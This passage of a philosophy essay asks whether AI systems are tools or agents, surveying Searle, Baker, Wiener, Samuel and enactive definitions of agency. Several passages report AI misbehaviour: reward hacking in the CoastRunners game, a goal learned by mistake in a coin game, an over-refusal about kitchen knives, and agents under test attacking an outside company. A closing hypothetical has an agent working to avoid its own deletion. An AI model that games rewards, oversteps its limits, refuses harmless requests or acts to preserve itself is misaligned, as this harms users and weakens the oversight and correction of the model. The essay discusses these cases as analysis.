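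| Chess program | The designers, who built it to win | The rules of chess | The program, by comparing possible moves |
| Language-model agent | The user sets the task, but the model may set smaller goals along the way | The user and the developers, sometimes with a test such as whether some code runs | Mostly the model, one step at a time |

A defender of the tool argument can say that only the target and the standard of success matter, because these make up a purpose. On that view, a language-model agent is still mostly a tool. But with people, we also count choosing the means as acting. Suppose a general orders a captain to take a city and decides what would count as taking it. If the captain gets his men in through an unguarded drain, we count going that way as the captain's own action.

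The captain also has purposes that the general didn't give him, such as getting home alive. If that is what makes him more than a tool, then how much a machine decides for itself is not enough to show whether it is a tool. It may choose every move in a chess game and still want nothing beyond what its designers wanted, if it wants anything at all.

### Adding with a machine

Fred Dretske sided with Searle against the computers of his day in a 1985 address, *Machines and the Mental*. He said that he lacked many skills, but nothing essential to belonging to "the society of rational agents". Machines, in a phrase that Dennett quotes, "do lack something that is essential". Dretske thought they lacked a causal connection between their symbols and the things those symbols stood for. He didn't mean that they lacked feelings. He pointed out that we don't think people are incapable of love because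 they can't do calculus, and he asked why a computer's inability to feel love should prevent it from solving problems.

In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) distinguishes the actions that agents perform with instruments from the operations that instruments perform themselves. For example, a carpenter drills the holes for a shelf, but the drill does the spinning. He argues that a computer only manipulates electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings, so adding is not one of the operations it performs.

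The argument from borrowed meaning to borrowed action is a good one, but it works only for actions that involve meaning something, such as adding, promising and apologising. If the "4" on the screen means four only to the user, it makes sense to say that the user added 2 and 2 with the machine. But a lift carries passengers to the sixth floor whether or not the numbers on its buttons mean anything to it. Likewise, a program can really delete someone's photographs even if its symbols mean nothing to it. To show that the deletion was a person's action, we would need an argument about purposes as well as one about symbols.

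*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) reproduces a 1991 debate in which the philosopher Larry Hauser argues that his calculator, Cal, thinks, because calculating is thinking and Cal calculates. Hauser answers Dretske's requirement that symbols be connected with things by saying that Cal can count key presses and the repetitions of its own loops, which may be enough for numerals. Rapaport replies that calculators think only in a weak and unexciting sense.

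Hauser also discusses the common complaint that computers have no will of their own and only do what we tell them. He asks how we know that people are any different. If we rely on an inner feeling of freedom, each of us can be sure only of himself. If we don't, we need a proof that human choices are free in some way that a computer's aren't, and he has no idea what that proof would look like. He insists that we apply to people any standard we use to rule out machines. That seems right, but the tool argument meets this demand fairly easily. It requires purposes of one's own, not freedom from all prior causes, and we have plenty of outward evidence that other people have purposes.

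### Raising an arm

Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it. Searle answers that my intention is, because it causes the movement. In *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, Hauser (1994) points out that this answer creates a problem for Searle's view of machines. If a robot has no intentions, then its raising its arm should be no different from its arm going up. But we can tell the difference between a robot raising its arm, a technician lifting the arm to check its alignment, and a short circuit making the arm jerk upwards. Hauser concludes that either robots have intentions or something other than intention distinguishes acts from movements.

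The difference between the robot's arm rising normally and a technician lifting it isn't enough to show that the robot acts in any interesting sense. A stomach churning after lunch differs in the same way from one that a surgeon is squeezing. So Hauser looks for a closer resemblance to human action. Suppose a robot raises its arm to flip a switch and turn on a light, and this alerts a prowler. The robot was programmed to turn on the light, and alerting the prowler is a side effect, as it would be for a person who flipped the switch. Similarly, when Hauser's computer starts his printer, it also sends an electric signal east, because the printer is in that direction. If he moved the printer to the other side of the desk, the computer would still start it, but the signal would go west.

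These examples show that the machine's behaviour is directed at something in particular, however an onlooker describes it. But they don't show whose purpose it is. When Hauser explains why the light was the robot's aim and the prowler wasn't, he appeals to how people designed and programmed it, and a defender of the tool argument would say the same. Hauser can reply that the program is now inside the machine and controls what it does. But a soldier's orders are also inside him once he has memorised them, and we can still ask whether he shares their aim or is only carrying out someone else's.

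Hauser distinguishes three senses of acting: the weak sense in which the wind uproots a tree, the purposeful acts of animals and children, and the deliberate acts for which we hold adults fully responsible. He thinks robots are capable of purposeful acts but not deliberate ones. The philosopher Keith Gunderson replied that such robots do act, but that this is no reason to credit them with minds. On Gunderson's view, Searle could be right that machines have no mental states but wrong to infer that they have no agency.

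### Baker's argument from the first person

In *Why Computers Can't Act*, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker (1981) gives a more demanding account of agency:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, a thing must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.
4. Therefore machines are not agents.

Baker treats the first premise as a definition. For the second, she relies on the philosopher Héctor-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend to do A is to be disposed to think, approvingly, "I shall do A." To intend to go home, Jones has to think of the person going home as himself, not just as somebody who happens to be Jones.

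She explains the difference with a story about J. Johnson, a New York multimillionaire. Kidnappers hit him on the head and leave him by a road in Vermont, and he ends up on a sheep farm with no memory of who he is. He reads in the newspaper about the missing J. Johnson and comes to believe that J. Johnson is rich, but not that he himself is. Later he wins the Vermont lottery, just as the newspaper reports that Johnson's empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he is rich and that J. Johnson is poor. "I am rich" and "J. Johnson is rich" must therefore be different beliefs, even though they are about the same man.

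Baker gives two main reasons for thinking that machines can't have first-person beliefs such as "I am rich". One is that a program works by rules, and no rule leads from facts about a person identified by a description to a first-person belief. Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at one, but he didn't conclude that he was Laius's killer. The other is that a machine could make mistakes about itself that a person can't. When Smith says "I have heartburn", she may be having a heart attack, but she can't be wrong about whose chest it is. A computer could answer questions about itself and another computer correctly when it used their names, but mix the two up whenever it used "I".

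Oedipus's case shows that it is hard to get from a description to "I", but a machine might not have to start with a description. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner, number 7 in an office building, returns to its charger when its battery sensor gives a low reading. It doesn't need to work out which robot the reading is about. But if it instead receives a message that number 7's battery is low, it will go back only if it also has a record that it is number 7. So a machine can have something like the gap between Johnson's two beliefs. The computer that mixes up "I" also shows only that some machines could make this mistake, not that all of them must be able to.

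Baker could say that the battery reading isn't a thought and that the robot isn't conscious of itself. She says that for machines there is no difference between scanning oneself and scanning a unit that is in fact oneself, just as a self-defrosting refrigerator defrosts a refrigerator that is in fact itself. That is true of the refrigerator, but it seems less true of the robot. If she means that only a self-conscious being can have a first-person perspective, the question is whether something must be self-conscious to act.

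Her view of animals makes this doubtful. She allows that dogs do things intentionally in a sense, but thinks they can't entertain the thoughts that full agency requires. Yet when a dog steals a sausage, nobody infers that its owner stole the sausage through the dog. So even if computers aren't agents in her sense, it doesn't follow that their designers or users do everything the computers do. She concludes that machines can't lie, try to avoid mistakes, make promises or be malevolent, and says in a note that even "solving a problem" doesn't literally apply to them. She doesn't claim that someone else must be doing these things instead.

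### Derived agency

That further claim appears in *Machine Intentions* (Berkich 2018), which describes a distinction in action parallel to the one between original and derived intentionality. A machine has derived agency if its capacity to act is only an extension of its designer's, even when its behaviour surprises the designer. Berkich, who counts Baker as a mentor, describes this view to argue against it. He notes that Baker's title says computers *can't* act, so she must show that machines necessarily lack a first-person perspective, not just that they lack one now.

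Instead of claiming that robots are self-conscious, Berkich argues that Castañeda asks too much of anyone who acts. If a caveman called Thog had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the sabre-toothed tiger" before he started climbing, he would probably die. Berkich prefers an account by Donald Davidson, which doesn't mention thinking of oneself as "I". On this account, a person does A with the intention of doing B if:

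1. he is in favour of doing B;
2. he believes that by doing A he will do B; and
3. these attitudes cause him to do A in the right way.

The words "in the right way" exclude accidents. Suppose Smith wants to go to London, England, and boards a plane marked "London" that is going to London, Ontario. A hijacker diverts it to England. Smith's wish and belief caused him to board, and he ends up where he wanted to go, but only by luck.

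Baker could object that the second condition still requires a first-person belief, because Smith has to believe that he himself will get to London. Berkich answers that a system only needs a belief that is in fact about itself, which requires it to represent itself but not to be self-conscious.

Berkich also thinks Baker's picture of programming is too simple. He compares it to a wind-up toy car with a set of notched plastic discs. Each disc steers the car along a different route, so whoever cuts the notches decides where the car goes. But if the car had a sensor and a disc that cut new notches whenever the car met an obstacle, its route would depend on information that its maker never had. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity worked somewhat like this. Mission control told a rover where to go, and the rover mapped the ground, compared possible routes and picked one. Berkich considers this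 a very crude way of forming intentions, and he admits that more argument is needed to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires at all.

The rovers are better evidence for Davidson's belief condition than for his other conditions. They had something like a belief about which route would get them to the rock, and it came from their own cameras. But the preference for getting to the rock came from mission control. The tool argument is about that preference, so its defenders can accept that a machine gathers its own information and still say that it uses the information for somebody else's purpose.

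Baker later loosened her requirements for agency. According to Berkich, she came to distinguish a robust first-person perspective, which only persons have, from a rudimentary one, which infants and many animals have and which is enough for minimal agency. A dog that wants a bone and digs where she remembers burying it acts from her own point of view, even though she has no concept of herself. Baker also came to think that artefacts are not inferior to natural objects just because people make them for a purpose. She thought the boundary between the two was already becoming unclear, citing examples such as rats whose movements people direct through electrodes in the brain.

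Someone might use this later view to argue that a rover has minimal agency, because it is at the centre of its own map much as the dog is at the centre of her world. But the dog wants the bone for herself. To treat the two alike, we would have to say that the rover wants to reach the rock, even though engineers gave it that destination.

### A person made in a laboratory

Premise 3 of the tool argument is that a purpose someone gives to a thing is not the thing's own. Suppose scientists build a human being, cell by cell, to guard a warehouse at night. She is an artefact, but after a few weeks she gets bored and decides to become a dentist. Being made for one purpose doesn't stop her from having unrelated purposes of her own. Searle can agree, because he believes that a manufactured nervous system sufficiently like ours would think. Dretske would probably want her to learn something first,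 which she would soon do.

The example doesn't quite refute the premise, since nobody gave her the wish to be a dentist. Suppose the scientists also wire her brain so that she loves guarding warehouses. She looks forward to her shift, turns down an easier job and is upset when somebody breaks in. We might feel sorry for her or think the scientists did something wrong. But it would be strange to say that she doesn't really want to guard the warehouse, or that when she chases a burglar, only the scientists are chasing him.

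The philosopher Alfred Mele uses a similar case in the debate about free will. A goddess called Diana assembles a fertilised egg so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will do a certain thing thirty years later. He does it after thinking it over and deciding that it is best. Philosophers disagree about whether Ernie is free or deserves blame, but the case puzzles them only because he has purposes of his own despite Diana's plan, makes up his mind and acts.

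So a purpose can be a thing's own even if someone else deliberately put it there. This leaves the tool argument without premise 3, but it doesn't show that any existing machine has purposes. Searle can say that a Mars rover, which lacks the guard's human brain, has the wrong kind of insides. As with Dennett's survival robot, that objection doesn't depend on somebody having built the rover, so the fact that machines have designers gives the tool argument very little support.

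### Tool views of language models

Some recent defenders of the tool view focus more on how people should treat machines than on whether machines could have purposes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them. Their view is partly a prediction and partly advice. Someone who believes that the systems are agents could still follow the advice, since managers also specify tasks for their staff and supervise them.

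Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are more dismissive in *The AI Con* (2025). They regard chatbots as machines for producing synthetic text, and they want people to be accountable for how they use chatbots. They are right that "the AI decided" can be a convenient excuse for an official. But we can object to the excuse without settling whether the machine decided anything, just as an official who lets a junior colleague make a bad decision isn't excused because the colleague made it.

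Another, more philosophical reason for calling language models tools is that they seem to have no stake in how they are used and to serve whatever purpose the user has. The same model will help a patient appeal against an insurer's decision and help the insurer reject the appeal. A barrister also argues for whichever side hires her, but she has her own reasons, such as her fee and reputation.

However, developers train models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a weapon. When a model refuses, it isn't serving the user's purpose, so a defender of the tool argument has to say that it is serving the developers' purpose. That is reasonable if the developers chose the rule and the request clearly falls under it. It is less convincing if the model refuses to answer a harmless question about kitchen knives, because neither the developers nor the user wanted that refusal.

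The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that some systems built on language models already have beliefs and desires, at least according to several leading theories of belief and desire. These systems store their goals, plans and memories as text and consult them before acting. In a 2023 experiment, researchers filled a simulated town with twenty-five characters built this way and gave one of them, Isabella, the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party at her café. The characters passed on the invitation in their conversations, and five of the twelve who had received one turned up.

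A critic can say that Isabella's goal was just a sentence the researchers wrote, and that it is no more a desire than a note in a drawer that reads "hold a party". But Isabella's sentence led to invitations and decorations, while the note does nothing. A functionalist would say that this makes the sentence at least a little like a desire. Searle would say that it has more effects than the note but is still only syntax. Both can agree that the researchers wrote it, because, as with the warehouse guard, who wrote the goal doesn't decide whether it is now Isabella's.

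Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle also reviewed in 2014, takes a position between these. He told The New York Review of Books at the time that the review was "astonishingly shallow and misguided", but he agrees with Searle that computers aren't intelligent. Unlike Searle, he thinks they are still agents, and he has described AI as agency without intelligence. He considers it a mistake to assume that whatever acts successfully must understand what it is doing.

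### Responsibility

People often care about the tool argument because they want to know who is responsible when a machine does harm. In 2006 the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson argued that computer systems are "moral entities" but not moral agents. Like Baker, she thinks they lack the intentions that agency requires. But she doesn't think they are neutral, because designers build them to behave in certain ways when a user gives them the right input. To understand the harm, we therefore have to consider the designer's and user's intentions as well as how the system was set up to work.

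Johnson was disagreeing partly with Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who had argued in 2004 that a system could be a moral agent without having a mind. It would have to interact with its surroundings, change its state without being prompted, and alter the rules that govern those changes. They distinguished accountability from responsibility, so that if a program is the source of some harm, we can correct or delete it without thinking that it deserves blame. Johnson can agree about correcting the program, but she fears that calling it an agent will draw attention away from the people who built and deployed it.

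In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias worried that if a machine learns to behave in ways its makers couldn't have foreseen, it may be unfair to blame them, and there may be no one else to blame. Johnson later answered that whether this gap in responsibility appears depends on what people decide. A society could refuse to allow a machine into use until somebody had agreed to answer for it.

The tool argument alone doesn't settle who is to blame for an accident involving a machine. Even if the machine never acts, its designer's blame also depends on whether she could have foreseen and prevented the accident, or had accepted the risk. And if the machine is an agent, people may still be responsible for what it does. Employers often have to pay for what their employees do at work, even though employees are agents.

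A court may need to say little about agency to hold a company responsible for its chatbot, as a 2024 Canadian case shows. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could travel first and claim a reduced bereavement fare later. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. A tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found this remarkable. It ruled that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. Nobody at the airline had decided to tell Moffatt something false, so it would be hard to argue that the airline lied to him through the chatbot, but the tribunal only needed to find that the airline had failed to take reasonable care.

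### Moral standing

How we treat machines could matter even if they are only tools, though some people infer otherwise. We can wrong a newborn baby, or a patient who is conscious but completely paralysed, though neither can do much. Likewise, a machine would have a moral claim on us if it could suffer, even if it never acted on its own. To conclude that machines have no moral standing, we would need a further premise, either that they feel nothing or that feeling doesn't matter, and the tool argument supports neither. Aristotle described slaves, who had purposes and feelings of their own, as living tools, so using something as a tool doesn't show that it lacks them.

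Something that pursues aims may not be able to be hurt. A company can pursue aims for decades, but most of us don't think it can be hurt. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues treat consciousness and what they call robust agency as two possible routes to moral standing, and recommend that AI companies start assessing their systems for both. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in a 2025 essay that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious, because people would start campaigning for their rights. He wants companies to build AI for people, not to be a person. His proposal about what to build would be unnecessary if being an artefact guaranteed that a thing could never be more than a tool.

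## What acting on its own would require of a machine

A mousetrap catches mice while the whole household is asleep, so in a sense it works on its own, but nobody thinks this makes it an agent. People who ask whether a computer acts on its own usually mean something more than that, though they don't all mean the same thing. The phrase has at least four senses, which a robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate:

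1. It acts with no operator present. The robot cleans the flat while its owners are at work.
2. It acts in ways that nobody foresaw. The robot gets over the edge of a rug by reversing at it, which its makers had never thought of.
3. It acts towards a goal that nobody gave it. The robot stops cleaning and starts collecting socks.
4. It acts for its own sake. The outcome matters to the robot, and not only to the people who want a clean floor.

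A machine can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. The mousetrap works unattended but does exactly what its maker expected. A chess program can surprise its programmers with every move, even though they are watching it closely and gave it its only goal. The warehouse guard acts for her own sake, but her goal came from the makers who wired her to love her job.

### Working unattended

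Engineers often call a machine autonomous if it runs without direct human control. This is one of Floridi and Sanders's criteria for an agent. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that an octopus's arm meets all of them. About three-fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its arms. An arm controls where it bends when fetching an object, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. But we can understand what an arm does only by considering the goals of the whole octopus. Figà-Talamanca thinks that we can likewise understand AI systems only by considering the people and organisations that use them.

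The octopus is a good example of why freedom from moment-to-moment control isn't enough for agency. It is less convincing as an analogy for AI systems, because an arm and its octopus live or die together, while a program can keep following its user's instructions long after the user has died.

### Lovelace and Turing on originality

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished building. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", and that it could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. In the same notes she suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a form it could work with, so she can't have meant that it would never produce anything new.

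Turing answered Ada Lovelace in his 1950 paper on the conversation test. If the objection was that a machine never does anything really new, he wondered whether people do either, since a person's original work might grow from a seed a teacher planted. He also replied to the objection that a machine can't surprise us by saying that machines often surprised him, mainly because he had calculated too hastily what they would do. He thought his critics were assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it, which is false. A programmer, for example, can write a few lines of code that print the digits of pi without knowing the thousandth digit.

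Surprise is weak evidence of originality because it depends on who is watching. Someone who calculated more carefully than Turing would have expected the results that surprised him. Turing gives a better answer later in the paper, where he proposes building a machine with something like a child's mind and teaching it, partly by rewards and punishments. He says its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. Such a machine might do things that nobody knew how to order it to do.

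Other researchers of the time had similar hopes. Mendon-Plasek's *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* describes how pattern recognition researchers in the early 1950s often defended machine learning by pointing to its apparent originality. A passage in *Computers and Automata* calls for a program that an operator could teach anything he chose, including things the programmer had never thought of.

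### Wiener and Samuel

By 1960 the debate had a working example, a checkers program that improved with practice, written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position by measuring features such as how freely each side could move, multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. As it played, it adjusted the weights and swapped unhelpful features for others on a list Samuel had supplied. Samuel kept the weight for being ahead in pieces fixed, so capturing a piece always counted in a position's favor.

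Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, reported in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that checkers programs of this kind were clearly better than their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play. He used them to attack the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that hasn't been put into it, from which people inferred that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener replied that even if we can eventually understand any machine we build, we may understand it too late to stop it. He compared us to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't feel his body's position. An owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum output might be bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production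 six months earlier.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. As quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out nothing that has not been put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are "subsidiary intentions" derived from these by rules the programmer has specified. Samuel thought that anyone who denied this had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

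Searle held another position. He believed that the brain is a machine and that people have real intentions, without believing in magic. Samuel is more persuasive about his own program. It found weights that he hadn't chosen, but its goal was still to win at checkers, because he had defined winning. The bottle factory also does what its owner specified. So Wiener can be right that we may fail to foresee or stop what a machine does, even if Samuel is right that it has no will of its own.

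Samuel hadn't changed his mind twenty years later. Commenting on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) approvingly quoted Wiener's former opinion that the danger in machines was not an independent will but a "material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel said that computers had become far more complex since 1952 but that the conclusion was still valid.

### What training puts in

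Samuel's position is harder to defend for programs whose behaviour comes mostly from training. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, explain how developers train a language model, using the words "Elephants don't play" as an example:

1. The developers start with a network whose parameters are random numbers. Given these three words, it might rate "purple" as the most likely next word.
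2. A training procedure compares this with the word that actually comes next in the text, "chess", and calculates the error, or loss.
3. The procedure works backwards through the network to find how to change each parameter slightly so as to reduce the error, and makes the changes.
4. It repeats this with other pieces of text until the errors are small.

Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations. People chose the text, the network's design and the measure of error, but nobody wrote rules about particular subjects such as elephants. If SAM produced the statement that a customer had eaten his hamburger, its programmers could point to the part of the restaurant script responsible. The developers of a trained model often have to study it as they would a natural object to find out why it produces a particular answer.

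Whether a designer put everything into a machine depends on what "put in" means. The claim is often roughly true if it means that everything the machine does results from what the designer did, but in that sense a farmer who plants an orchard also puts in the shape of every apple. If it means that the designer chose everything the machine does, it is false for trained machines. Samuel needs this stronger meaning, because he says that the machine's intentions are the programmer's, and an intention that nobody had can't be the programmer's.

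In 2016, for example, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners by rewarding it for points. They assumed it would get points by racing well. Instead it found a lagoon and circled there, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and did not finish the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. Samuel could say that going in circles was a subsidiary intention, derived from getting points. But the researchers wanted points only as a sign of good racing, so the circling followed from their measure of success, not from their intentions.

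Training can also produce something that looks like a goal nobody specified, not even as a measure of success. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a program on a game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the end, although it had never been rewarded for reaching the end itself. This behaviour may be too simple to count as a goal, and a critic could call it a habit of running right, but it is hard to see who intended it.

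Chance also makes a language model less predictable. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and developers usually have the system pick one partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) objects that randomness isn't authorship. That is right, since a roulette wheel is unpredictable too. Keshet argues less convincingly that a model comparing several solutions doesn't really deliberate, because every step is still a statistical selection of tokens. As defenders of the systems reply point out, what is true of each step may not be true of the whole.

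In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked an outside company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. No operator was directing each step, and the testers hadn't planned the attack. It is less clear that the agents had a goal nobody gave them, because they could have wanted to know how the test was scored in order to do well in it. The attack also doesn't show whether anything mattered to the agents themselves.

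### Goal-seeking as feedback

To decide whether a machine has a goal that nobody gave it, we need to know what having a goal involves. Wiener proposed an answer in 1943 with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow. Their paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, counts behaviour as purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the thing reaches a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful in this sense. Although people make clocks for a purpose, a clock's behaviour isn't purposeful, because it isn't moving towards a final condition.

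The torpedo works by negative feedback. It detects how far off course it is and uses the difference to correct its steering. A thermostat does the same with heat. If it is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 18, it turns the heating on, then turns it off when the room reaches 20. If someone opens a window and the temperature falls, it turns the heating on again. A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom whenever someone pushes it, but nothing in the marble measures how far it has to go. Barandiaran (2025) draws a related distinction in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, arguing that in agents goals take the place of equilibria.

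Wiener thought that nervous systems use feedback too. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch describes how Wiener compared the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, with the controls of gun turrets and cranes. Each has to calculate in advance how to bring a moving mass to rest in the right place, or the mass will stop short or overshoot. The 1943 paper gives the example of a patient with a damaged cerebellum who tries to lift a glass of water to his mouth. His hand swings further and further from side to side until the water spills.

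Feedback also separates a thermostat from Searle's falling stone, which doesn't measure its distance from anything or correct its path. But feedback doesn't show that a goal is the machine's own. The thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees because someone turned the dial to 20. It would keep the room at 5 just as reliably if someone turned the dial to 5, and neither temperature is better for the thermostat.

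### Systems that make themselves

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things differ from other systems because they produce themselves, a property they called autopoiesis. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, explains that an autopoietic system is a network of processes whose products keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings. A cell's chemical reactions make its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than itself.

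Self-production seems to supply what the thermostat lacks. Sugar helps a bacterium keep producing itself, and poison stops it, whether or not anyone has a use for the bacterium. So some outcomes are good or bad for the bacterium in a way that 20 degrees isn't good for a thermostat. Maturana and Varela at first described living systems as purposeless. The use of self-production to explain goals came mainly in later work, some of it Varela's.

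A candle flame helps to keep itself going by melting the wax that feeds it. Tomczyk mentions flames and hurricanes as things that nobody would call agents, and she reports two ways of excluding them. The biologist Howard Pattee requires an agent to be able to select between alternatives. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo requires it to be adaptive, meaning it can do something to improve its situation when conditions worsen. A bacterium that is running out of sugar can do this by swimming somewhere else, but a flame that is running out of wax just goes out.

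### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), combine these ideas in a definition. They begin with what most earlier definitions have in common, which is that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they derive three conditions:

- Individuality. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a workplace only because somebody treats them as one.
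- Interactional asymmetry. The system must be an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings, at least some of the time.
- Normativity. The system must regulate what it does by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by them.

They don't think any two of these are enough. Someone with the tremors of Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of the movements, but no norm of hers regulates them. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets a need defined by the kitten's own norms, but the mother is the agent.

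Interactional asymmetry is the hardest condition to define. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider saying that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird uses the wind's energy. They also consider measuring whether the agent or its surroundings has more influence. But gravity controls a diver's fall almost as completely as that of someone who has slipped off the same cliff, and only the diver is acting. They therefore say that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other:

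dS/dt = F<sub>Q</sub>(S, E)

dE/dt = G<sub>Q</sub>(S, E)

Δp = H<sub>T</sub>(S), where p is in Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of its environment and Q is a set of conditions. The equations for S and E have the same form, because how each changes depends on both. The asymmetry comes from the equation for p, which is some of the conditions in Q. In that equation, the agent's own state changes those conditions during a period T. The diver's muscles change her situation from standing on rock to falling freely, and after that it is mostly gravity that moves her.

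A thermostat also changes the conditions in a room when it turns on the heating, so this equation isn't enough to pick out agents, and much depends on individuality and normativity. Barandiaran and colleagues support the individuality condition with a regress argument. If a thing were an individual only because an observer treated it as one, the observer would have to be an individual too, which would require another observer, and so on. This is a good reason to think that some things are individuals whether or not anyone treats them as such, but it doesn't show that only those things can act.

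Barandiaran and colleagues use the bacterium as their model of an agent, and Barandiaran and Almendros apply the same conditions to language models. The thermostat is easy to add:

| Condition | Thermostat | Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | No. People assemble it and decide what counts as part of it. | Yes. It makes its own membrane and replaces its own parts. | No. People build and maintain it, and it is unclear whether the agent is the model, the computers or the current run. |
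| Interactional asymmetry | Barely. It switches the heating, but only as the room's temperature dictates. | Yes. It drives and steers its own movement. | Partly. A person starts it, but its own plans and notes guide what it does next. |
| Normativity | No. Someone sets the dial. | Yes. It needs sugar to keep going. | No, according to Barandiaran and Almendros. Its developers choose what training rewards. |

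A language model without any additions does nothing until it gets a prompt, and responding doesn't change the model. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to carry out his plans. A language-model agent's stored notes and plans help it in a similar way, because what it writes at one step affects what it does at the next. Barandiaran and Almendros admit that this makes the machine more of a source of its own activity.

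They are stricter about norms. One sign that a model has none of its own, they say, is that it can find mistakes in its earlier answers when asked, but never does so unprompted. That is no longer good evidence, because newer models that write out their reasoning often correct themselves partway through. A more important reason to think a model has no norms of its own is that the measure of success in training comes from outside it. But Barandiaran and colleagues accept that some norms, such as social ones, come at least partly from outside, provided that the individual internalises them and that success or failure affects it in some way.

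A trained model may have internalised its developers' standards, in the sense that they still shape its answers when no developer is present. Failure has less effect on it. An error during training changes the model's parameters, but in ordinary use the model can fail at the same task a thousand times without its parameters changing. If it keeps notes, failure might change those.

### Having something at stake

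Functionalists can object that self-maintenance is another kind of organisation, and that a machine could have it. The machine might repair its own parts, find its own power and avoid whatever would damage it. Barandiaran and colleagues agree that agency isn't restricted to living organisms. Tomczyk thinks an artificial autonomous system would be functionally indistinguishable from an organism without being biologically alive. So defenders of the three conditions needn't share Searle's view that the material might matter. They disagree with many functionalists about whether a system has to maintain itself to act.

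Barandiaran and Almendros point out that for computationalists, who define minds by how they process information, an agent doesn't have to perceive the world directly. If you read that it is going to rain and conclude that you should take an umbrella, it makes no difference to the inference that you haven't seen the clouds. Language models make such inferences well, so on this view it is hard to deny that they are agents. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that not every output is an action, just as being blown towards a bicycle isn't the same as reaching for it. But functionalists can accept this by adopting Davidson's requirement that beliefs and desires cause an action in the right way, which being blown by the wind doesn't meet.

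The stronger reply to functionalists is that present machines have nothing at stake. A bacterium that can't find food eventually dies, but a language-model agent that gives a bad answer is no worse off. Sileno and Zurek (2023), in *Between Hammer and Terminator*, suggest that maximising reward in machine learning is comparable to an instinct for self-preservation, though designed rather than evolved. The comparison is weak because the reward is only a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the program. A program that gets no reward keeps running until somebody changes it or switches it off.

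A self-driving car that goes to a charging station when its battery is low seems closer to the bacterium. Figà-Talamanca answers that the AI system is preserving the car and not itself. That doesn't rule out self-preservation, because a brain also preserves itself by keeping its body fed. A better reason to treat the car and the bacterium differently is that the bacterium constantly has to rebuild itself, while a car with a flat battery stays intact for months. Even this difference isn't absolute, since some bacteria form spores that can lie dormant for years.

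Suppose a language-model agent runs on a rented server and has to pay the rent by doing odd jobs online. If it misses a payment, the server's owner deletes it and all its copies. When money is short, it takes on more work and moves to a cheaper server. This agent would have to do certain things to continue existing, and it could fail. People would still make its chips and electricity, and they could cancel the arrangement, but a pet rabbit also depends on people for its food. Barandiaran and colleagues require only that an agent contribute to sustaining itself, so the language-model agent would be at least a borderline case under their definition.

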